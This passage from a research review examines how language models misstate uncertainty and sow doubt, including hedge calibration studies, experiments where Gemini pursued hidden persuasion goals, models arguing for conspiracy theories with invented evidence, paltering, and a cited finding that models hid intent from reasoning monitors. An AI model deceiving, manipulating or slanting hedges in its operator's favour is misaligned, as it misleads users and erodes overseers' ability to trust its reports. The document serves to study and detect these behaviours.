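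Eikema and colleagues measure expressed confidence by converting hedges into numbers, using research on how people interpret them. They count "possible" as 40 to 55%, "likely" as 55 to 70% and "certain" as more than 90%. "Tarvene likely causes asthma" would therefore match the model's internal confidence. "Tarvene causes asthma" would overstate it by about 33 points if readers take a plain statement as complete certainty.

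Words for uncertainty correspond only roughly to probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17 to 89%. A small gap between a model's internal confidence and the confidence it expresses may therefore mean nothing, and only large or repeated gaps are informative.

Researchers can also read the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer, or ask it for a percentage. Tao, Yeh and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) that companies often hide the probabilities and that users rarely ask for percentages. A percentage is also a written expression of the model's confidence, so it can be as misleading as a hedge. None of these methods shows that a model has beliefs or feels doubt.

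### Faithful to the model but wrong about the evidence

Eikema and colleagues call an answer faithful when its expressed confidence matches the model's internal confidence. A faithful answer can still be badly wrong. If a model learned about tarvene mainly from varnish makers' leaflets, it might answer ten times out of ten that the solvent is harmless. "Tarvene is certainly harmless" would then be a faithful answer, even though the studies contradict it.

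The same thing can happen with doubt. Suppose the evidence warrants a credence of 95% that tarvene causes asthma:

| Internal confidence | Wording | Faithful to the model? | Accurate about the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "Tarvene causes asthma." | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | "It is possible that tarvene causes asthma." | No | No |
| 50% | "It is possible that tarvene causes asthma." | Yes | No |
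| 50% | "Tarvene causes asthma." | No | Yes |

A reader cannot tell the two "possible" answers apart, and both leave lingering doubt. But the model with 95% internal confidence needs better wording, while the one with 50% needs better information, for example from looking up the studies. The plain statement from the model with 50% confidence is accurate only by luck, because the same certain wording would mislead readers whenever the model favoured a wrong answer.

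A poorly informed model could still avoid misleading anyone by keeping its own ignorance separate from the state of the research. It could say "I don't have reliable information about the studies of tarvene," so that the reader knows to look elsewhere, instead of "The evidence is unclear," which presents the model's lack of information as a gap in the research.

### How well hedges mark errors

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether a model's ordinary wording signals its mistakes to readers. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the essential detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

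The best reply to an incomplete question is usually to ask what the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of incomplete questions and answered the rest. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time on incomplete questions, compared with 39.1% on complete ones. Across both kinds of question, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and this share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

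Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Sadi and colleagues measured how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.56, on a scale where 1 means every wrong answer sounded more doubtful than every right one and 0.5 means the wording was no better than chance.

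A rough calculation shows why the score was so low. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, the chance that only the wrong one has a hedge is 0.247 × 0.889, or about 22%, and the chance that only the right one does is 0.753 × 0.111, or about 8%. In the other 70% of pairs, both answers have a hedge or neither does. Counting half of those pairs as successes gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The published figure differs slightly because it also accounts for emphatic words such as "definitely".

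The 11.1% of right answers that were hedged matter most for lingering doubt. Some of those hedges may have matched the model's actual uncertainty, because it may have favoured the right answer only slightly. Sadi and colleagues could not check this because the service they used did not return the models' probabilities. Like the mould leaflet, confident errors can also leave lingering doubt about the right answer by making a wrong one look certain.

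The 75.3% figure warrants some caution because Sadi and colleagues' raters classed words such as "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some "unhedged" answers contained a mild hedge. Every prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first, then completely after they reread the definitions and scored it again. But the main pattern had appeared before, in a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Ulmer and colleagues describe. In that test, ChatGPT wrongly identified news articles 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

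Telling a model to hedge when uncertain can make its expressed confidence a better guide to whether its answers are right. Tao and colleagues gave models short factual questions from a set called PopQA, with and without this instruction. With it, the AUROC, which measures how well expressed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.57 to 0.71 for a large Qwen3 model. The researchers measured calibration separately, because a model can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that expressed 90% confidence in every answer and was right nine times out of ten would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

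A model might also use hedges in an unusual but consistent way. If "perhaps" always meant 80% in one model's answers, its users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of tasks for this kind of consistency. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedge in new answers. The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 points on the same task, depending on the model, and 12 to 29 points on a different one.

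Most of the models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). A user who learned what "perhaps" meant in a model's answers about history could not rely on it meaning the same in answers about medicine.

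### Three causes of a mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may simply lack accurate information. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false claim serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The model's statement is the same in each case, and exaggerated doubt about tarvene could have the same three kinds of cause.

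A language model can misstate uncertainty because it is unable to word it accurately, even when it has the right numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this by showing nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood next year. For each set, a model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well the order of its phrases matched the order of the numbers, with a deduction for unused phrases.

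OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates varied. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave the models summary figures so that they did not have to calculate them. The scores did not improve, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty was in turning numbers into words.

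This is good evidence of a weakness in wording, though the test probably exaggerates it. For events with roughly even odds, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points, so a careful person might also have described nearly all of these estimates as fairly certain. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers compared its phrases with the variance of the estimates instead of with their original measure.

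Training can also produce a habit of sounding certain. Many tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Sadi and colleagues use this argument, taken from a 2026 paper by Adam Kalai and others, to explain why their models guessed so often. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

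Other habits may produce too much doubt. Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of hedges depends heavily on the kind of text, so a model could hedge as much as medical writing usually does, whatever the evidence in a particular case. They also explain that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame if they are wrong. A model trained on human writing could copy these patterns without sharing those motives.

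*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a similar pattern in replies to users' factual errors. The researchers gave seven models false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers. Only 65.3% of replies to the students and professors contained any objection, and 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or agreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed them in 60.1% of its replies to them. A typical indirect objection was that a statement "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

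Calling a falsehood an oversimplification implies that it is roughly true, which leaves doubt about the correct answer. Ignorance does not fully explain these replies, because the models generally objected more often when a user asked directly whether a statement was true. They also objected less to a statement that the user credited to a textbook than to one credited to a friend. Some of the failures to object are understandable, since the students and professors had asked for sources, not a correction. But if a model can identify an error and still praises it, there is a problem with its wording or habits.

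A model can get a goal from an instruction or from training. A varnish seller might tell its chatbot never to discourage a purchase, and the chatbot might then describe strong evidence against tarvene as mixed. If a developer rewarded long conversations during training, a model could learn to say whatever kept users talking. Shi and colleagues mention that such goals could lead a model to overstate its confidence, which can make a claim more persuasive, or to understate it, which can help the model avoid commitment or accountability.

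On one account, calling a misleading output strategic requires evidence that the system was pursuing an objective, represented misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. A chatbot that hedges in its owner's favour might meet none of these conditions, because it might only be copying the tone of the sales material in its instructions.

Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If a model lacks information, its hedges should become more accurate when the prompt includes the studies. If it cannot put the strength of evidence into words, its hedges should stay inaccurate even with the studies, but without consistently favouring one side. If the cause is a habit, the problem should appear no matter who benefits and should respond to further training. If the cause is an instruction to protect varnish sales, deleting the instruction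 should remove the excess doubt about tarvene, and telling the chatbot to promote a tarvene-free rival should produce excess certainty instead.

A learned goal is harder to detect because researchers have no instruction to delete. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's behaviour under different incentives, reading its written reasoning, checking whether its actions match its stated intentions, and examining its internal representations. Written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Shi and colleagues also cite research in which models hid their intent and kept exploiting flaws in the reward after developers made monitoring of their reasoning part of training.

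A model may agree with users out of habit, because it represents agreement as a way to earn good ratings, or for both reasons, and its replies would look the same in each case.

### Whether deception requires belief or intent

Shi and colleagues define deception as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". Under this definition, deception can result from inability, habit or goals. The definition is practical to apply because it doesn't require showing that a model believes or intends anything.

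The definition is also broad enough to count a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high as deceiving its owner. In ordinary speech, deception suggests at least an intent to mislead, and the usual account of lying also requires the speaker to disbelieve what they say. On this narrower view, one could say that a model that misstates uncertainty out of habit misleads people but does not deceive them.

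The disagreement is partly about words, because Shi and colleagues make the same distinction under other names. They call misleading outputs "behavioral" deception when they are side effects of training, and "strategic" deception when the system selects them to advance an objective. The choice of word still affects what people expect to find. "The chatbot deceived its customers" suggests a plan, so it is fairer to use the phrase without explanation only after establishing that the chatbot's hedges serve a goal.

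Their taxonomy also lists seven things a model can misrepresent. One is "belief and uncertainty", which covers the model's reports about its own confidence and the limits of its knowledge. The taxonomy divides the mechanisms of deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading someone with technically true statements and is close to paltering.

Nearly all the main table's entries for belief and uncertainty, such as "claimed certainty" and "unflagged knowledge gaps", concern too much confidence. Exaggerated doubt about research often belongs elsewhere in the taxonomy. If a chatbot wrote that "not all studies agree" about tarvene, it would be describing the studies, not its own confidence, so the sentence would count as a pragmatic distortion of a claim about the world.

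Few tests check whether a language model misstates uncertainty. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). All 50 tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Only three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main subject. A model could do well on most of these tests and still write the exaggerated tarvene leaflet, because the leaflet contains no invented facts.

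### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

If the mismatch between internal and expressed confidence is largely a habit, further training should reduce it. Eikema and colleagues tried this with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which creates training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model a question ten times and keep every answer.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step when they made their training examples, because at least 98% of the answers contained a single claim.)
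3. For each claim, count how many of the other nine answers contradict it, and calculate the internal confidence.
4. Choose the hedge that matches this confidence.
5. Rewrite the answer to include the hedge.

In the tarvene example, this would produce seven training examples like "Tarvene likely causes asthma" and three like "It is unlikely that tarvene is harmless". The researchers then train the model on these hedged answers so that it can hedge suitably without answering ten times for every user. This training doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct. The researchers keep the minority answers to change the model's wording without changing how often it gives each answer.

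Eikema and colleagues tested the method on three fairly small models, training them on 5,654 PopQA questions. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 by measuring the gap between internal and expressed confidence at each level of internal confidence, then averaging. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before the training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after the training. It scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it had not trained on.

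Accuracy fell slightly. The model answered 21.9% of PopQA questions correctly, down from 23.6%, and the largest drop on any of the three question sets was 3.6 points. Adding a phrase such as "It is likely" after each answer worked less well than including the hedge in the sentence itself. For one of the three models, the added phrase worked no better than a prompt that asked for hedges.

These results suggest that the original models' wording left out information that was available from their answers. Complete inability is therefore a poor explanation for the mismatch, at least on short factual questions.

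The method's choice of hedges is a serious weakness. More than half of the hedges that the tuned OLMo 2 13B produced on PopQA were "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, it called it "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed a film called *Two of Us*. This means only that the model's other answers rarely named him, but a reader would take it as a reason to rule him out. If a model named ten different directors in ten attempts and one was right, the method would teach it to call the right answer impossible. The result would be faithful by Eikema and colleagues' measure but still leave readers with a large and unwarranted doubt. "I don't know who directed it" would be more accurate.

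Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that a tuned model can be confidently wrong, because the method doesn't correct its errors. They tested only short answers and don't know how well the method would work on longer ones. Summarizing the tarvene research would be harder than giving a short answer, because the model would have to express near-certainty about the effect, give a range for its size and state that the mechanism is unknown.

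### A paired test for slanted hedging

A paired test could show whether a model's hedges favour one side, which a faithfulness score does not. The test would hold the evidence fixed, change only whom the conclusion favours, and compare the hedges. For tests of deception in general, Shi and colleagues similarly recommend varying whether misleading someone would serve the model's apparent interests.

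Researchers could begin the test by giving the model two prompts with the same account of the eleven tarvene studies and the same instruction to write a short summary of the evidence for customers. In one prompt, the company that runs the chatbot sells varnish containing tarvene, and in the other, a competitor sells it. Researchers would collect perhaps a hundred summaries from each prompt and repeat the exercise with other invented products, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about real ones. People who did not know which prompt a summary came from would rate how certain it made the harm sound, from 0 to 100.

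Suppose the average rating is 88 when the competitor sells the varnish and 63 when the chatbot's own company does. The evidence is the same, so the 25-point gap is a slant. A third prompt that names no company would help show which summaries are slanted. If those summaries also averaged 88, the chatbot would be adding doubt in its own company's favor. If they averaged 63, it would be adding certainty against the competitor. The researchers would still have to judge which rating fits the evidence, because a model's summary can be inaccurate even when the prompt names no company.

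The test also needs a version with weaker evidence, such as six positive studies out of eleven. If the ratings hardly changed, the model would be failing to convey the strength of evidence, and equal ratings in the main comparison would not show that it was fair. The raters should also record omissions, because two summaries can use the same hedges while only one mentions that asthma became rarer where workshops stopped using the solvent.

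It is hard to change only the beneficiary between prompts. If one prompt also made the harm more serious, a model could reasonably apply a different standard of proof. If one company had paid for the studies, readers would have a reason to trust them less. Sadi and colleagues had a similar problem in a separate experiment that asked the same 50 safety questions but described the user differently. Safety warnings appeared in 90.8% of replies to an anonymous user and 99.2% of replies to a patient, but the patient's prompt also mentioned a new prescription, which might justify more caution.

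Other experiments already use parts of this design. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues presented the same kinds of numbers as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights. The subject affected how well many of the models chose their words, but not in a consistent direction, and it hardly affected GPT-5.4. *Pushback in a Haystack* kept a false statement the same and changed its supposed source. A test for slanted hedging must instead vary who benefits.

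Even a clear gap would not show what caused it. If the gap disappeared when researchers removed an instruction to protect sales, the instruction would be the likely cause. If it remained, the chatbot might have learned a goal of helping the company that runs it, or it might have a habit of softening evidence against anything its prompt presents favourably. Researchers could distinguish the two by having a customer praise the competitor's varnish. A chatbot with the habit should then soften the evidence against that varnish too, while one with the goal should not.

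## Experiments on AI systems that mislead or cast doubt

The paired test would show whether a model slants its wording, but not whether anyone is left with a lingering doubt. To find that out, researchers have to let people talk to a model or read its text, then ask them what they believe. Most such experiments have tested persuasion in general, so only some of their results are relevant to the tactic.

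### Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view of a public policy or their preference between two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had the hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. The researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to deceive the participant or invent information in the other half.

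Some participants had started out on the opposite side to the cards or the model. The table shows how many of them changed sides:

| Subject | Read the cards | Gemini with only a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini persuaded more people than the cards did on policy and investments, but telling it to manipulate them made little difference there. On supplements, it beat the cards only when told to manipulate. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made its conversation duller, and participants found it more repetitive on that subject. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

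The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, hostility towards an out-group, doubt about the user's own perception, and "doubt in environment". They used another language model to judge only the policy conversations, the subject on which they had checked its accuracy. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and no such instructions.

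The cue closest to misrepresented uncertainty is "doubt in environment", which means making users distrust what other people and institutions tell them. A chatbot would be using both the cue and the tactic if it told a varnisher to ignore the safety leaflet about tarvene because officials are always changing their minds.

The "doubt in environment" cue only partly matches this tactic, however. Its definition doesn't mention the strength of the evidence, so a fair warning about an unreliable newspaper could count as manipulation. It also covers doubt about sources but leaves out most doubt about claims. The judge would probably not flag "Estimates of the risk vary" or the mould leaflet, because neither criticises a source. In simulated conversations where Gemini only had to help an artificial user reach a decision, cues appeared in just 1.9% of its replies, but doubt in environment made up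 a larger share of them than when Gemini had a side to argue. Some of the replies containing that cue may have been ordinary advice to check a source.

In the conversations with real people, doubt in environment and hostility towards an out-group were positively correlated with belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were negatively correlated with it. These results are weak evidence about what persuades people, because the researchers compared several cues with several outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

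Even a reliable correlation would not show that the cue changed anyone's mind, because Gemini's techniques were selected during each conversation and could depend on what the participant had said. For example, guilt would look ineffective if Gemini used it mainly when participants resisted. If Gemini mainly questioned the news media after participants had complained about them, doubt could look effective because those participants were easy to persuade anyway. To test whether the cue itself had an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations contained it.

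The counts are also rough. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. In a small further check, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts agreed even less with ordinary raters.

A more basic limitation is that questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition have no well-supported answer. Participants who changed sides may therefore have been manipulated, but they did not acquire a lingering doubt in the sense defined here. The study still shows how hard it can be to notice that a source is one-sided. In the policy conversations, when Gemini was secretly arguing for one side, participants gave it an average of about 3.6 out of 5 for providing a "balanced and objective perspective".

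### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the tactic in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, because good evidence usually contradicted the claims their participants discussed. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the claims false and 2% true. A model that makes someone more confident in a false conspiracy theory also makes them less confident in the well-supported account of what happened.

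The researchers ran four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 could continue. A language model then argued for or against the theory, as instructed, in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes.

In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. Participants' average belief in the conspiracy started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the conspiracy and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two changes could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

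The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results in the second study, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. It followed the instruction to argue for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, so OpenAI's safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

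Such a large change was unusual. Arguing for a conspiracy tended to produce many small shifts, and very large shifts were more common when the model argued against one. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model persuaded many people that the theory might have some merit, without fully converting them.

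Small shifts like these resemble lingering doubt more than conversion to a new belief. They can still matter when a decision requires a high standard of proof, as the safety inspector's did. Because the participants were already undecided, the experiments show that a model can deepen existing doubt, but they don't show that it can create doubt in someone who was nearly sure.

A rough calculation suggests how much a person's starting belief matters. A rise from 55% to 68.6% multiplies their odds on the conspiracy by about 1.8. The same multiplier would take someone who began at 5% to only about 8.6%. The exaggerated tarvene leaflet moved its imaginary reader from 5% doubt to 40%, which requires multiplying the odds by nearly 13. Real people do not update this neatly, and a confident sceptic might dismiss the model or find its claims more surprising. Costello and colleagues leave the question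 of sowing doubt in sceptics to future work.

### The accuracy instruction

In the third study, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among the 818 participants, belief in the conspiracy rose by 4.55 points when the model argued for it, compared with 11.9 points in the second study. Belief still fell by about 11 points when the model argued against it. The instruction therefore made the model more effective at reducing belief in the conspiracy than at increasing it, which it had not been before.

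When told to support the conspiracy, the model did not really try in 14.8% of conversations, which accounts for part of the change. It often started listing facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, so for the overall average to rise by 4.55 points, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. GPT-4o therefore kept roughly two-thirds of its usual effect when it did argue for a conspiracy with mostly accurate claims.

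The claims were mostly accurate. The fact-checking model rated 5.9% of them as false in the third study, down from 22.8% in the second. In the quarter of the third study's conversations whose claims were most accurate, participants who heard the case for the conspiracy still became about 5 points more confident in it.

Costello and colleagues link this remaining effect to paltering. They think the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true statements side by side so that readers would draw a false conclusion. The tarvene leaflet that calls for more research misleads in the same way.

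Paltering is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers rated whether each claim was accurate but did not count how often the model omitted context or implied something false. The remaining false claims could also account for some of the effect. Another AI system did the fact-checking, and it may have passed some false claims.

The comparison between the two studies also needs some caution because Costello and colleagues recruited the participants separately instead of randomly assigning people to a model with or without the accuracy instruction. Participants in the third study were about eleven years younger on average, and its analysis was not registered in advance. However, they do not seem to have been harder to persuade in general, since the arguments against the conspiracy worked about as well as before.

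### Correcting the false claims

After each conversation in favour of a conspiracy, the researchers told the participant that the model had probably given them false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, average belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft finished at 10%.

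The second conversation withdrew the invented evidence and also gave people reasons to reject the conspiracy, much as the model did when it argued against one from the start. This is probably why belief ended below its starting point.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, from a system that had the first model's exact statements and instructions. Participants also had to confirm that they understood they had probably been misled. Some may have remained persuaded despite the average result, and a rating taken straight after a correction does not show whether the doubt later returned.

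Paltering would also be harder to correct in this way, because it leaves few false claims to rebut and people tend to hold on to what they have inferred themselves, as with Rich and Zaragoza's burglary stories.

### Differences between newer models

For the fourth study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, all with their developers' normal safeguards. The researchers again permitted the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which they told the model to argue for the conspiracy:

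| Model | Tried to argue for it | Share of claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to argue for a conspiracy, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in 15.6%, so the people it talked to usually ended up believing the conspiracy less. The other three models followed their instructions. They were also effective when told to argue against a conspiracy, with Claude lowering belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

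Claude raised belief the most, although it made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini. A high rate of false claims was therefore not necessary for a large effect. The comparison does not prove that accurate claims persuade better, because the models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. Such a model might still exaggerate doubt when asked, because that request can be harder to recognise as harmful than an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory and make up evidence. For example, it could accept a harmless-looking request for a cautious leaflet about a solvent and write "not all studies agree" when nearly all of them do.

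The participants in this study also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against their conspiracy theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but both increases could be due to chance. People can therefore become more doubtful of a well-supported account without saying so in public, and a researcher who tracked only posts would miss much of the change.

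Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since released newer versions of their models. The results are a poor guide to how these newer models behave, because models from the same company can differ greatly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o promoted conspiracies in nearly every conversation, while GPT-5.2 did so in about one in five.

### Claims, accuracy and hedges

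Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of what makes a model persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Some methods of further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and some prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that, where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

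The methods worked by getting models to present more information, and a model that has to produce many facts quickly may make more mistakes, so the results do not mean that people preferred false claims. A developer who trained a model only to persuade could still make it less accurate without intending to.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026), supports the idea that the amount of information matters. The researchers compared several AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy questions. The AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

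The researchers then made the AI write replies as short as the debaters' and just as slowly. Under this restriction, it had no advantage over debaters who had since been coached on how it argued. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the restriction. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

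The restriction is good evidence that length and speed matter, because the researchers imposed it themselves. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because it is a correlation across only 13 groups, and shortening a reply changes more than the number of claims in it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants were poor at noticing false claims. They were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). A reader who cannot recognise a false statement during a conversation is even less likely to notice a true statement that leaves out context.

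This study is also one of the few to look at hedges. The AI models used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but also fewer words that strengthen a claim. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the AI's advantage did not shrink, so confident wording probably does not explain it.

That result is weak evidence on whether hedges can create doubt. The persuaders chose their own words, so those who hedged more may have differed in other ways. They were also arguing for a position, and hedging their own claims weakens their case. A writer using the tactic instead hedges the claim they want the reader to doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how often persuaders hedged the opposing side's claims.

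The most useful new evidence comes from September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after their conversations and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. A single conversation with an AI model can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months. These opinions were about policy, and doubts about a scientific finding might fade at a different rate.

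### Detecting doubt in AI-written propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to turn the main points of news articles into propaganda. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. The study did not test how the articles affected readers, and developers have since replaced all three models.

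The researchers trained six more classifiers, each to detect one technique in sentences: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling), and exaggeration or minimisation. All three models used loaded language, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation more than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the human writers, and Mistral about twice as often. Llama and Mistral used less name-calling than the human writers did.

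The main analysis left out doubt because the doubt classifier agreed poorly with people. Three human annotators had marked the techniques in 200 of Llama's articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the classifier's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 for doubt, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language.

The annotators did not agree well about doubt either, with agreement scores of 0.46 and 0.30. The classifier mostly picked out questions, such as "Did they even really deploy the thing?", and often missed doubt expressed as a statement. It also read one sentence at a time. That is usually enough to spot a loaded word, but judging whether a doubt is reasonable requires knowing the evidence behind the claim.

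A better classifier would not fully solve this problem, because Jose and colleagues define doubt as questioning the credibility of someone or something. That definition covers justified criticism but leaves out sentences that merely make a strong finding sound weak. To detect misrepresented uncertainty, a system would need to compare the text with a summary of the evidence.

Jose and colleagues also tried to make models write less propaganda. They first gave GPT-4o a general instruction not to produce any, and then asked for it as before. The classifier still labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda. Further training worked much better. The researchers collected pairs of articles on the same subject, one propagandistic and one neutral, and used them to train Llama 3.1 in three ways:

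- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) showed the model only the neutral articles as examples to imitate.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to make the neutral article in each pair more probable than the propagandistic one.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) did both at once, rewarding imitation of the neutral article while penalising the other.

They then asked each version of the model for propaganda on 250 new subjects:

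| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles labelled as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people who checked 50 of the ORPO model's articles agreed almost completely that they were not propaganda. So the training reduced the kind of writing it targeted, at least for requests like these.

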